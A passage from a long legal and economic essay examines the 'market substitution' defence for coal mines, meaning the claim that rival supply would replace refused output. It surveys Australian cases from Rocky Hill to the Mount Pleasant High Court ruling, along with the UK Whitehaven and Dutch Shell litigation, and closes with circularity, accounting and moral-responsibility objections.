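The local case against the mine was strong. The pits would have been up to 220 metres deep, with some homes about a kilometre away. To hide the pits, the company planned an earth bank about 2.5 kilometres long and up to 40 metres high, which would also have looked out of place. About 90% of the 2,570 public submissions opposed the mine. Preston found that it would damage residents' way of life and sense of place, and that the company's proposed remedies would not work. He also doubted the mine's benefits. The company's forecast of local gains assumed that 75% of the workers would live near Gloucester, but at the neighbouring Stratford mine the figure had been 38%, and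 it rose to 60% only after the owner began counting a larger area as local.

Walker thought that the company would probably have struggled to get the mine approved in that valley, whatever the judge decided about climate change. Preston did not say that he would have refused the mine for its emissions alone, or that he would have approved the same mine in a better place. He acknowledged at paragraph 526 that neither the Paris Agreement nor the Australian and state emissions targets prohibited new coal mines.

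### Criticism and replies

Lawyers who act for developers focused on the conflict with Queensland, where courts had generally accepted the market substitution argument. Zillmann and McCredie (2019), in *NSW Court's ruling on climate change raises concerns for coal industry*, found the ruling on market substitution surprising and noted that Preston had not cited the Queensland cases on that point. This is a gap in the judgment, because he knew of those cases and cited two of them at paragraph 502 on whether Scope 3 emissions count.

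One reply is that each court was making findings on the evidence in front of it. Floro and Brown's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) defends the judgment in this way, stressing that Preston relied on up-to-date expert evidence and established planning law. Floro and Brown worked on the case for Groundswell Gloucester, so they were hardly neutral. A weaker reply is that the Queensland cases concerned thermal coal, as the law firm Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* (2019) observes. That difference should have helped Gloucester Resources, because power companies have more alternatives to coal than steelmakers do.

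Both law firms argued that parliament, not a judge, should decide whether emissions from foreign steelworks can stop an Australian mine. But Preston was applying the state's planning rules, so their complaint is really about the legislation. Zillmann and McCredie did call for clearer direction from lawmakers.

In the Energy Policy Institute of Australia's *One judgment brings upheaval for energy and climate policy in Australia* (2019), Robert Pritchard disputed the finding on causation, calling the causal link between a single project and climate change "illusory, if not false". He gave little argument for this, and it conflicts with the roughly linear relationship between total emissions and warming, which implies that each extra tonne has an effect, though a tiny one. His objection would be stronger if he had shown that Rocky Hill would add no extra tonnes, but that depends on whether coal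 from elsewhere would have been substituted for the mine's. He was right that Preston could have refused the mine on local grounds without discussing the climate.

Greg Evans, chief executive of the Coal Council of Australia, made the best economic objection. In World Coal's *Coal Council of Australia criticises court's declining of Rocky Hill application*, he predicted that producers with spare capacity in the United States, Canada, Russia and Mongolia would benefit from the refusal. Preston's doubts about whether other governments would approve new mines do not address this objection, because an existing mine with spare capacity may not need a new approval. Evans did not say how much of the coal these producers would replace, or at what price.

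Later evidence gives his side some support. Between 2020 and 2023 China unofficially restricted imports of Australian coal, which had made up about 26% of China's thermal coal imports and almost half of its coking coal imports. The UQ Gas & Energy Transition Research Centre's *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* (2026) reports that China's coal use did not fall. Chinese mines produced more, and China bought more from Indonesia, Russia and Mongolia, which became a major supplier of coking coal. The researchers think that emissions very likely rose, because some of the Indonesian coal contained less energy and power stations had to burn more of it.

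This shows that a large buyer can replace a major supplier quickly, even for coking coal. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a mine is refused, because China's restrictions left Australian companies free to sell their coal elsewhere, whereas coal from a refused mine never reaches any buyer. China's coal use did not fall, but that does not show what it would have been without the restrictions. A government worried about energy security may also pay for replacement supplies that an ordinary market would not provide.

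No higher court tested Preston's reasoning. Gloucester Resources gave notice in March 2019 that it intended to appeal, but dropped the plan shortly before the May deadline, according to the case summary *Gloucester Resources case*. His findings about the coal market would have been hard to overturn. Walker recounts that when another company appealed against his 2013 refusal of a mine extension, the appeal judges could not see how his way of weighing the economic experts' evidence was an error of law. The state's mining lobby dismissed Rocky Hill as a one-off, according to International Coal News' *Gloucester ruling divides opinion on mining and climate change*. But within eight months the state's planning commission had refused another large coal mine, at Bylong, on similar climate grounds.

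## How have other Australian courts and ministers answered the argument?

Most Australian decisions before Rocky Hill favoured the developers. Between 2012 and 2015 Queensland's Land Court accepted the market substitution argument for three large mines, and by 2017 higher courts had declined to overturn its reasoning or a federal minister's similar view. All three mines were to produce thermal coal, which many countries export, so replacement is more plausible than it was for Gloucester's coking coal, although power companies also have more alternatives to coal than steelmakers do.

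### Three Queensland mines

Queensland's Land Court hears objections to proposed mines. It takes evidence from witnesses, much as a court does in a merits appeal, but only recommends an outcome. Ministers and officials then grant or refuse the mining lease and the environmental permit.

Friends of the Earth objected to Xstrata's proposed mine at Wandoan, west of Brisbane, because of the emissions from burning its coal. In *Xstrata Coal Queensland Pty Ltd v Friends of the Earth* (2012), the court's president, Carmel MacDonald, found that Queensland's mining law required her to consider harm caused by "operations" on the lease, which she read as including mining the coal but not customers burning it. She also accepted that stopping the mine would not lower world emissions, because buyers would get their coal elsewhere. Her reading of the law was enough to reject much of the objection, even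 if buyers could not have replaced the coal.

The court relied more heavily on substitution in *Hancock Coal Pty Ltd v Kelly* (2014), which concerned the Alpha mine in central Queensland's Galilee Basin. Paul Smith, the court member who heard the case, found that power stations would burn the same amount of coal with or without Alpha, because coal was plentiful and demand for electricity determined how much they burned. He recommended refusing the mine unless tougher conditions protected local groundwater supplies.

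Coast and Country, a group that objected to the Alpha mine, sought judicial review and lost twice. It argued that the Land Court should have assessed the emissions from Alpha's coal without considering what other mines would do. In *Coast and Country Association of Queensland Inc v Smith* (2016), the Queensland Court of Appeal accepted that the Land Court could consider emissions from burning exported coal when weighing the public interest. But it held that the Land Court could also consider its own finding that those emissions would be no lower without the mine.

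The appeal judges could correct only legal errors, so they did not decide whether power stations would burn the same amount of coal without the mine. If Smith had found that rivals would replace only part of Alpha's coal, the appeal ruling would not have prevented him from counting the rest against the mine.

Adani's Carmichael mine, also in the Galilee Basin, was the biggest of the three. The objectors' climate scientists told the Land Court that the mine and its coal would cause about 4.7 billion tonnes of emissions. That was 0.53% to 0.56% of what the world could emit after 2015 and still be likely to stay below 2°C. In *Adani Mining Pty Ltd v Land Services of Coast and Country Inc* (2015), MacDonald again found that the mine would not increase world emissions, because other coal would take its place. She recommended approval with conditions.

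Carmichael is so large that even a small shortfall from perfect substitution matters. Each percentage point below 100% would add 47 million tonnes to world emissions, more than the 37.8 million tonnes that Preston attributed to the whole Rocky Hill project. At an illustrative rate of 95%, Carmichael's net emissions would be about 235 million tonnes if the rival coal were equally dirty. Evidence that coal is plentiful supports a rate above 90%, but not 100%. If the rival coal were about 5% dirtier, net emissions would be zero, but a developer would need evidence about particular mines and their customers to show that.

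What happened to the mines afterwards also weakens the claim that the market would fill any gap. Glencore, which took over Xstrata, shelved Wandoan in 2013. Adani first sought to produce 60 million tonnes a year at Carmichael but opened it at about 10 million. If investors would not fund mines that already had government support, it is doubtful that they would have funded equivalent new mines elsewhere. Existing mines could still have produced more coal, so this is evidence only against replacement by new mines.

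Justine Bell-James and Briana Collins criticised the Queensland rulings in *"If We Don't Mine Coal, Someone Else Will"* (2020), published in the *Environmental and Planning Law Journal*. They called perfect replacement an assumption that the courts should stop making, and contrasted the Queensland cases with the US rulings and Rocky Hill, where judges had demanded evidence or found the economics faulty. Their criticism is convincing against the Land Court, which made the findings about the market, but less so against the Court of Appeal, which had little room to overturn a weak economic finding unless no evidence supported it.

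### Federal ministers

Carmichael also needed federal approval, and the environment minister used the more cautious version of the argument, that nobody could tell whether the mine would raise net emissions. The Australian Conservation Foundation argued that he had not properly considered how burning the coal would affect the Great Barrier Reef. In *Australian Conservation Foundation v Minister for the Environment* (2016), Justice Griffiths of the Federal Court held that the minister had considered the question and was entitled to find the effect too uncertain. Three judges of the same court dismissed the foundation's appeal in 2017.

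Preston faced much the same uncertainty at Rocky Hill and held it against the company, because he was deciding the application himself. The Federal Court was deciding whether the foundation had shown a legal error in the minister's reasons, so the uncertainty favoured the minister.

The next federal challenge became known as the Living Wonders case, after a campaign by the Environment Council of Central Queensland. In 2022 the group asked the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, to reconsider how the government was assessing many coal and gas projects, and sent her a large body of climate science. In May 2023 she declined to change the assessments of two mines in New South Wales, Whitehaven's at Narrabri and MACH Energy's at Mount Pleasant.

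Federal law counts an indirect consequence as an impact of a project only if the project is a "substantial cause" of it. Plibersek accepted that climate change threatened the places and species the law protects. But she reasoned that each mine would contribute very little to climate change, and that other coal would probably replace any coal they did not supply, so she could not conclude that either mine would raise net emissions. Justice McElwaine upheld her decisions in October 2023, and three appeal judges agreed in *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024). The judges again reviewed whether the law allowed her reasoning, not whether she was right about the coal market.

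Plibersek might have reached the same result without mentioning substitution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. The roughly 870 million tonnes expected from the Mount Pleasant expansion would therefore cause about 0.0004°C of warming, even if no rival replaced any of the coal. A minister could decide that such a small contribution was not a "substantial cause" of damage to a reef or a forest. Preston had rejected that kind of reasoning, but he was applying a planning statute that did not contain that phrase. The appeal judges remarked that the federal act was poorly suited to threats like climate change. Plibersek approved both expansions in September 2024.

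### Bylong and Youth Verdict

Decisions against developers have come from bodies that could weigh the evidence themselves. In September 2019 the New South Wales Independent Planning Commission refused a thermal coal mine in the Bylong Valley, partly for its emissions and partly for the damage it would do to groundwater, farmland and scenery. The commission followed Preston's reasoning in rejecting the market substitution argument.

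The developer was KEPCO, South Korea's state-controlled electricity company, which planned to burn the coal in Korean power stations. It had an unusually good argument that other coal would replace the project's, since a utility that loses one source can say with some confidence that it will buy the same amount elsewhere. But substitution would not be perfect even then, because some of the replacement coal would otherwise have gone to other buyers, who would burn less. The forecast therefore has to cover the whole market, not just the developer's own demand.

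KEPCO could seek only judicial review, because the commission had held a public hearing. It lost in the Land and Environment Court in 2020 and the Court of Appeal in 2021, and the High Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The judges could decide only whether the commission had acted lawfully, a limit that had protected approvals in Queensland and here protected a refusal. Upholding the refusal did not make the commission's view of the coal market a rule for later cases.

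In October 2019 the state government introduced a bill to stop planning authorities from imposing conditions about overseas emissions, and to remove the reference to downstream emissions from the state's mining policy. Parliament never passed the bill. A later version of the policy became the basis of the High Court's Mount Pleasant ruling.

Queensland's Land Court changed direction in *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd* (2022). Clive Palmer's company Waratah Coal wanted to open another thermal coal mine in the Galilee Basin. Burning the mine's coal would release about 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Youth Verdict, a group of young Queenslanders, objected along with supporters of the Bimblebox Nature Refuge, a protected area on the mine site.

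Waratah argued that its coal would displace lower-quality coal, so the mine would leave world emissions unchanged or reduce them. The Land Court's new president, Fleur Kingham, was not persuaded that the evidence showed this. She treated the earlier conclusions about Alpha and Carmichael as findings of fact on the evidence in those cases, which left her free to reach a different conclusion. This is consistent with the 2016 appeal ruling, which allowed the court to rely on a finding of full replacement but did not require it to make one.

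The outlook for thermal coal had also worsened since 2015. Kingham saw a real risk that falling demand would make the mine unprofitable before the end of its planned life, which reduced the economic benefits she could credit to it. That risk is a weaker reason to doubt that others would supply the coal, because falling demand can raise or lower the substitution rate.

Queensland's Human Rights Act 2019 gave the objectors an argument that earlier objectors had lacked. Kingham found that the mine would limit rights including the right to life, children's rights and the cultural rights of First Nations peoples, and that its benefits did not justify those limits. She recommended refusal, and in April 2023 the state's environment department refused the environmental permit.

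### Mount Pleasant in the High Court

The Mount Pleasant expansion, which Plibersek had declined to reassess, also needed approval from New South Wales. The expansion led to the first climate case in Australia's highest court. MACH Energy wanted to run its open-cut mine near Muswellbrook until 2048 and double its output from 10.5 million to 21 million tonnes a year. The plan would dig up about 444 million tonnes of coal in total (Crosby 2026, *The High Court coal win that may close the door it opened*). Scope 3 emissions made up about 98% of the project's expected emissions.

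The Independent Planning Commission approved the expansion in September 2022, and a local organisation, the Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment Group, sought judicial review. The group lost in the Land and Environment Court in August 2024 but won unanimously in the Court of Appeal on 24 July 2025.

The Court of Appeal held that the planning act required the commission to consider both what the mine would add to climate change and what climate change would do to the Upper Hunter while the mine was running. The commission had considered only the first, according to Climate Case Chart's *Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment Group Inc v MACH Energy Australia*. The court's declaration that the approval was invalid was conditional, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Changes to greenhouse gas assessment for major projects in NSW*, and it left the Land and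 Environment Court to consider further orders.

Substitution could have mattered on that ground. If rival coal would have warmed the Upper Hunter just as much, MACH could have denied that the mine caused any of the local harm. The issues listed for the appeal included whether there was a causal link between the mine and local effects, but the High Court did not need to decide that. In *MACH Energy Australia Pty Ltd v Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment Group Inc* (2026), all five judges held that the commission had properly considered the mine's likely impacts, so they overturned the Court of Appeal's reasoning.

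MACH still lost, by three judges to two, on the local group's alternative argument. The state's resources policy requires a planning authority to consider whether to impose conditions to keep a mine's greenhouse gas emissions as low as practicable. The majority held that this covered Scope 3 emissions and that the commission had not properly considered such conditions for them. Justice Gordon, quoted by Climate Case Chart, criticised the commission for asking only whether those emissions were "appropriately regulated and accounted for" through national policies and international agreements. Hilson (2026), in *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation*, explains that the commission had to show it had considered conditions to minimise the emissions, not just say it had considered the emissions themselves.

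The commission's mistake resembles Gloucester Resources' argument at Rocky Hill that emissions from burning exported coal are for the importing country to deal with. Market substitution is a separate argument, and the High Court did not rule on it. The summary of issues on the High Court of Australia's page for the case, *MACH Energy Australia Pty Ltd v. Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment*, does not mention substitution. The deciding question was whether the commission had considered conditions, which concerns the commission's own reasoning and does not depend on whether another mine, such as one in Indonesia, would have supplied the coal instead.

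Substitution may matter more when an authority chooses the conditions. MACH could argue that a limit on its sales would cost money without minimising emissions, because its customers would buy from other mines. But the policy refers to the emissions of the development, which suggests gross emissions. On that reading, a condition that halved the mine's output would halve its emissions, and the response of other mines would be relevant only to whether the condition was worth its cost.

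#### How far the ruling reaches

The judgment did not prohibit the expansion. According to Climate Case Chart, the High Court sent the case back to the Land and Environment Court, although some reports said it had invalidated the approval. The Land and Environment Court must decide whether new conditions can repair the approval or whether all or part of it is invalid.

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for other mines. Elaine Johnson, whose firm represented the local group, said it applies broadly. Ella Vines, a lawyer and researcher at Monash University, said it interprets a New South Wales provision that has no direct equivalent in Queensland. Both spoke to the news agency AAP for The Queenslander's *‘Bulletproof’* (2026). In the same report, the federal resources minister, Madeleine King, said federal approvals would not be affected. Planning lawyers quoted in Law360 Australia's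 *High Court Emission Ruling's Narrow Focus May Blunt Impact* also thought the ruling's narrow legal basis could limit its influence. Vines and King have the stronger case on binding law, because the majority's reasoning depends on the wording of one state policy. Courts elsewhere may still find that reasoning useful where their own statutes refer to downstream emissions.

### What the governments did next

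MACH already had permission to keep the mine open until the end of 2032. The state's planning department granted the extension in August 2026, while the High Court was still considering the case, and let MACH dig 12.5 million tonnes a year (Xinhua, *East Australian coal mine granted 6-year extension*, 2026). But the company wanted to produce more, and warned that up to 400 workers could lose their jobs.

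The state government introduced the Mount Pleasant Mine Bill on 10 November and parliament passed it on 21 November, according to MiningMX's *New South Wales passes law to allow major coal mine expansion* (2026). The act lets the mine produce up to 16.5 million tonnes a year until 2032 or until it gets a new planning approval. MACH must first sign an agreement guaranteeing the jobs of its permanent workers. Smith (2026), in *Bill to protect Mount Pleasant mine jobs passes, as critics claim 'overreach'*, reports that the company must also report on its workforce every quarter, and that the minister for natural resources can order mining to stop if the company breaks the guarantee.

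The act adds 4 million tonnes of coal a year to the August limit. At the full expansion's rate of roughly 2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of coal, the extra coal would cause about 8 million tonnes of gross emissions a year. If rivals would otherwise have supplied 90% of that coal, and theirs produced the same emissions per tonne, the net figure would be about 0.8 million tonnes. The government defended the act by citing jobs and certainty for workers, so its case did not need a forecast about rival mines.

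Critics objected mainly to the method. Anthony Whealy, a former judge of the state's Supreme Court, called the plan "reprehensible", according to The Point's *Michael Caton condemns Minns’ move to undermine High Court coal ruling* (2026). In a YouGov poll commissioned by two groups that campaign against coal, 54% of the state's voters wanted the normal planning process to continue and 16% supported a special law. The act also leaves the original application to mine until 2048 unresolved. Johnson told The Point that it was back before the Land and Environment Court.

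Crosby predicted in October that a backlash might shut Scope 3 emissions out of planning decisions altogether. The government has not gone that far. According to Smith, the bill imposed Scope 3 conditions, including a rule that MACH may export coal only to countries with emissions policies in line with the Paris Agreement. The government is also drafting guidance that would apply its Scope 3 approach to future coal mines.

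An export rule of this kind is a weak way to cut emissions because of substitution. If MACH can't sell to one country, it can sell to another, while the excluded country buys from a different exporter. The same coal gets burned unless the rule excludes so many buyers that MACH has to produce less or accept a lower price. A limit on tonnage would cut emissions more, because rivals would replace only part of the lost output.

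The government took these conditions from the Hunter Valley Operations mine. The planning commission had approved its expansion, the largest coal project ever proposed in New South Wales, a week before the High Court ruled. Drugmand (2026), in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*, reports that the state's Greens party expected the approval to face "significant legal difficulty". The mine's owners have a defence that MACH lacked, because their project already carries conditions on Scope 3 emissions. An opponent would have to argue that the commission had not seriously considered stricter ones, such as a lower limit on production. In November the government was still using the Hunter Valley conditions as its model.

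Queensland's government responded by promising to protect its coal industry from similar rulings. Premier David Crisafulli said he would make the state's laws "even more bulletproof" if necessary. His government had already introduced legislation that would let only local councils and landholders within 125 kilometres object to a mining lease. Rebekkah Markey-Towler, another Monash researcher, told AAP that community groups could not have brought the Waratah challenge under those rules. The restriction would not change the law on market substitution, but fewer people could call economists and climate scientists to test a developer's forecast.

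## If rivals really would replace the output, is that a reason to approve the project?

In the Rocky Hill case, Preston held that an unacceptable harm stays unacceptable even if another mine would cause it. A developer can reply that refusing the project prevents no harm if other mines would supply every tonne. But even if the substitution rate is exactly 100% and the rival coal is equally dirty, the developer still has to show that a government should approve the mine.

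### The case for counting only the difference

A government deciding on a mine is choosing between a future with it and a future without it. If both futures contain the same amount of carbon dioxide, refusing the mine doesn't reduce climate damage for anyone. But it does deprive the miners of jobs and the state of royalties, which go to wherever the coal comes from instead.

People already count substitution when they like the project. A wind farm helps the climate only because other power stations burn less fuel when it runs, so measuring its benefit requires comparing emissions with and without it. West Cumbria Mining, which wanted to open a coking coal mine at Whitehaven in north-west England, made this point in the High Court in London. In *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, the judge, Holgate (2024), rejected the comparison on the ground that producing green energy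 is an intrinsic feature of a wind farm. That doesn't fully answer the company, because green energy cuts emissions only if it displaces something dirtier.

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) gave a similar example in *Milieudefensie v Shell*, a Dutch environmental group's case against the oil company. If Shell starts selling gas to a factory that used to burn coal, the emissions from Shell's products go up, but the world's emissions may go down. Counting only gross emissions would make that sale look entirely harmful.

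Anyone who wants to know whether a decision helps the climate needs to know the net change in emissions. But a net change of zero only removes one reason to refuse the mine, and gives no reason to approve it. The mine still needs benefits that outweigh its noise, dust and damage to the landscape, and rivals might provide those benefits too if the mine were refused.

### Net emissions and gross jobs

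Suppose a mine brings $300 million a year in benefits and causes 10 million tonnes of emissions, which do $100 of damage per tonne. Rivals would replace 90% of its coal with equally dirty coal that brings the same benefits per tonne elsewhere.

| How the government counts | Benefits ($m) | Climate damage ($m) | Balance ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything gross | 300 | 1,000 | −700 |
| Everything net | 30 | 100 | −70 |
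| Benefits gross, emissions net | 300 | 100 | +200 |

The mine passes only when the government mixes the two methods. If B is the gross benefit, C the gross climate damage and s the substitution rate, the consistent net balance is

(1 − s) × B − (1 − s) × C = (1 − s) × (B − C).

As long as the substitution rate s is below 100%, it changes the size of the balance but not its sign. A mine that does more harm than good before substitution is counted still does so afterwards. At exactly 100% the balance is zero, and the government has no reason to prefer approval or refusal. Substitution can therefore justify approving a harmful mine only if rivals would replace a larger share of its harms than of its benefits.

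Replacing rivals' output can be a reason to approve a project if their coal is dirtier or costs more. West Cumbria Mining's market expert put the cost of Whitehaven coal at about $70 a tonne, compared with $75 to $165 for coal from the United States. On those figures, each tonne of American coal displaced would have saved $5 to $95, a real gain even if emissions stayed the same.

Location matters more in practice, because a government may reasonably care more about its own citizens' jobs than about replacement jobs abroad. If it does, the last row of the table fairly describes the mine's effects on local people and the world's climate. That row doesn't show that the mine makes the world better off, and a government that relies on the row should admit that it is counting only local benefits.

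At Whitehaven, the minister counted the mine's economic benefits in its favour while accepting that American mines would cut production. If production moved from America to Cumbria in this way, American miners would lose work as Cumbrian miners gained it. Holgate did not rule on whether the minister should have taken the American job losses into account.

### Two mines that cite each other

Suppose one country is considering a new coal mine, A, and another country is considering a rival mine, B. Steelmakers would buy 10 million tonnes of coal a year from whichever mine opened, and would split their orders if both did. If neither opened, they would use more scrap instead. Burning the 10 million tonnes would release 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

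| Annual emissions (million tonnes) | B approved | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| **A approved** | 20 | 20 |
| **A refused** | 20 | 0 |

A's and B's governments each expect the other mine to open, so each finds that its own mine adds no emissions. Both mines open with these official findings, but together they add 20 million tonnes a year. The real figure would probably be higher, because competition between the mines would lower the price of coal and steelmakers would use more of it.

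Both governments' arithmetic is correct. If B is certain to open, A adds no net emissions. But each government treats the other's approval as fixed, when that approval depends on the same reasoning. If A's government refused, B's government could no longer cite A, and B's net emissions would rise from zero to 20 million tonnes.

Suppose each government thinks that 20 million tonnes of emissions would outweigh the benefits of its mine. If mine A were refused, mine B's government would refuse B too, so the forecast that B would replace A would be wrong. The same applies to a queue of ten such mines. If the first nine were refused, the tenth would have no replacement, and its government would refuse it. The ninth mine's developer could then not claim that the tenth would replace it, and the same would be true of each earlier mine, back to the first. The developer's forecast is true only if some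 government in the queue would approve its mine despite the emissions.

Some governments would approve a rival mine. A rival may also be an existing mine with spare capacity, which doesn't need a new approval. In either case, the forecast that rivals would replace the output may be correct, and it isn't circular. The circularity objection is strongest when a proposed mine cites other proposed mines as substitutes, or when one authority controls the substitutes, as the US Bureau of Land Management did across much of the Powder River Basin.

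Governments could avoid the problem by assessing the mines together. If they also want a figure for each mine, they can use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each mine adds over every order in which the mines could open. Whichever mine opens first adds 20 million tonnes and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 10 million. These shares divide responsibility but are not forecasts of what refusing one mine would save, because refusing A would still save nothing if B were certain to open.

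A refusal might also persuade other governments to refuse, but the evidence for this is testimony rather than measurement. John Ashton, a former British climate envoy, told the Whitehaven inquiry that approval would seriously damage Britain's ability to persuade other countries to act. Holgate held that the minister had failed to deal properly with this concern. The Hague Court of Appeal, however, called the possible effect of an order against Shell on other investors "too speculative".

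### Responsibility for a harm that someone else would have caused

Philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse for decades. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Like a mining company whose rival has dirtier coal, George would make the outcome worse by refusing.

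A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong, because it makes George as responsible for what he fails to stop others doing as for what he does himself. The example is persuasive for a person with deep convictions, but less helpful for a planning minister, who is supposed to decide on the public's behalf and whose own convictions matter less.

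Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's convictions. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, so a test that looked at each of them separately would find that neither harmed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Mines A and B fit this description if both open, since together they cause emissions that neither adds alone.

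His principle fits less well if A opens and B never does, because then only one mine has produced any coal. Philosophers call this pre-emption, as when a gunman shoots someone and an accomplice who was ready to fire doesn't need to. In "Causation" (1973), David Lewis accepted that in such cases one event can cause another even if something else would have brought it about anyway. The gunman still killed the victim, and a mine likewise causes the emissions from its coal even if a rival was ready to replace that coal.

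Holgate reached a similar conclusion about Whitehaven from environmental law. He separated two chains of cause and effect. In one, steelmakers would burn the mine's coal. In the other, the cheaper coal might lead American mines to leave some of theirs in the ground. He said that a saving in America could offset the emissions from Whitehaven's coal, but those emissions would still be an effect of the mine. The company had argued that with no net increase there was no significant effect to assess. Holgate replied that this "proves too much", because nobody would then have to study the emissions or the substitution that was supposed to cancel them.

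The company also relied on an Irish case about a cheese factory that needed 450 million litres of milk a year. Planners there had found that farms would produce the milk with or without the factory. Holgate thought the case did not support the company. The factory would have used milk that farmers were already producing, whereas the Whitehaven mine would have brought new coal to the surface.

None of this shows that a government should refuse the mine. Someone who judges decisions only by their results can agree that the mine causes its emissions and still ask what refusing it would achieve. To answer, an opponent must also argue that a government should not permit certain things even if others will. Most people accept this about selling weapons to an army that is massacring civilians. It is harder to accept about coking coal, because steel is useful and many governments allow the trade.

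### What the Whitehaven minister actually found

In December 2022 the British minister responsible for planning approved the Whitehaven mine, which was due to produce about 60 million tonnes of coking coal by 2049. The developer, West Cumbria Mining, estimated that running the mine would cause 1.85 million tonnes of emissions after mitigation. It promised to offset these and called the project a net zero mine. Its environmental statement left out the emissions from burning the coal, which Michael Grubb, a professor who gave evidence for local objectors, put at about 220 million tonnes.

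The company's fallback argument was that its coal would replace American coal in British and European steelworks, and that the American mines would then produce less. Grubb showed that this argument depended on almost perfect substitution. Even at a substitution rate of 99%, the coal would add 2.2 million tonnes of emissions, more than the mine's own mitigated emissions, and at 90% it would add 22 million.

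The company replied that he had ignored the higher emissions of American mines. After the minister's decision, its consultants calculated in a note that the project would break even at a substitution rate of about 92%, which implies that American coal caused roughly 9% more emissions per tonne, including transport. But as Holgate pointed out, about 55 million tonnes of American coal would still have to stay in the ground until 2049 simply because European steelmakers had found something cheaper. The company's own market consultants expected Asian demand for that type of American coal to grow.

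The company said the minister had accepted that substitution would be perfect or nearly perfect. Holgate found that the minister had never settled on a view. In his decision letter, the minister referred to "a significant degree of substitution" but also to a "broadly neutral" effect on global emissions, and wrote that total emissions would not materially change whether or not substitution was perfect. Holgate could not reconcile these statements. He quashed the approval in September 2024, two months after the government had stopped defending it.

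The judgment does not rule out net accounting. Holgate accepted that cuts at American mines could count in the project's favour if the company produced evidence of them, alongside a full assessment of the emissions from its own coal. Since this was judicial review, he didn't decide how a minister should weigh the result.

Even proof of perfect substitution would not have been enough for approval. Under English planning policy, a coal mine should be refused unless it is environmentally acceptable or its benefits clearly outweigh its impacts. The minister had found that the Whitehaven mine would harm a local valley and a heritage site, so the company needed to show benefits as well as zero net emissions.

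### Shell: selling less and producing less

The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its group's net emissions, including Scope 3 emissions, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell argued that other companies would supply whatever it stopped supplying. According to the later appeal judgment, the district court rejected this argument because any reduction in greenhouse gases helps to limit climate change. A reduction in global emissions does help, but Shell was disputing that its cuts would lead to one.

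The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It rejected the Scope 3 claim mainly because climate science did not provide a percentage that applied to Shell in particular. Even on Milieudefensie's own calculations, experts disagreed widely about the cuts needed by 2030. For oil, the lowest figure was 28.5% and the highest 51.7%, and the figures for gas were spread almost as widely, between 30.1% and 50.5%.

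The appeal judges then accepted a version of the substitution argument as an additional reason. Dutch law requires claimants to have a sufficient interest in what they ask for. The court tested this by comparing the situation with and without the order. Only about a third of Shell's reported Scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced itself, and the rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. Since the order let Shell choose how to comply, Shell could have made the whole 45% cut by reselling less, without closing any wells. The other producers would have sold the same fuel through another company.

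Shell's economist compared this with the 2001 collapse of Enron, a large American energy trader, which affected the spot market for oil for only a few months. Milieudefensie replied that Shell also provided ships, storage and finance that a rival could not quickly replace. The court was not persuaded by this reply, because Shell could sell less fuel and still offer those services to others.

Milieudefensie's experts also cited research on ending new fossil fuel licences in the United States. It found that each unit of lost production would cut world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 units, which implies a substitution rate of 40% to 80%. The court considered this a poor guide to Shell, partly because a restriction on the whole United States would be much larger. That reason is weak, because the substitution rate hardly depends on the size of the restriction. But the court was right to distinguish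 limits on sales from limits on production. If a trader stops reselling a barrel of oil, the barrel is still for sale, but if a producer never pumps it, either another barrel has to be pumped or someone has to use less oil.

The appeal ruling therefore gives little support to a company that wants to open a new mine or oil field. The judges thought it plausible that meeting climate goals would require limits on the supply of fossil fuels as well as on demand. They said that Shell's planned investments in new fields "may be at odds" with its duty of care, but they did not have to decide the point. They also described how new fields can lock in fossil fuel use: most of the cost comes at the start, so once a company has built the infrastructure, it has good reason to keep selling cheap fuel for decades, which makes it harder for cleaner energy to compete.

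The court also rejected Shell's claim that it had no influence over its customers' emissions. In June 2026 a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026). A company may have to account for those emissions even if an order to cut them by a fixed percentage would be ineffective.

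Milieudefensie took the Shell case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell still calls a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. Shell (2026) says the Supreme Court will review whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons, so it may not revisit their findings about the oil market. Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in mid-October, and Chambers expects a judgment between April and September 2027 (*Climate Change Regulation 2026*, 2026).

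Milieudefensie has begun a second case against Shell. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* places the case in a trend towards asking courts to order specific, preventive conduct instead of an overall result. An order not to develop new fields would avoid the problem that defeated the 45% target, because Shell could not comply by giving up some of its trading.

### Which objections defeat the defence?

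The circularity objection defeats the defence when the replacement coal would come from another proposed mine whose government would refuse it if its emissions counted, but not when it would come from an existing mine with spare capacity. The lopsided-accounting objection defeats any claim that substitution makes a harmful mine good for the world, unless the rival coal is dirtier or costs more to produce. It limits, but does not defeat, the argument of a government that openly puts local jobs first.

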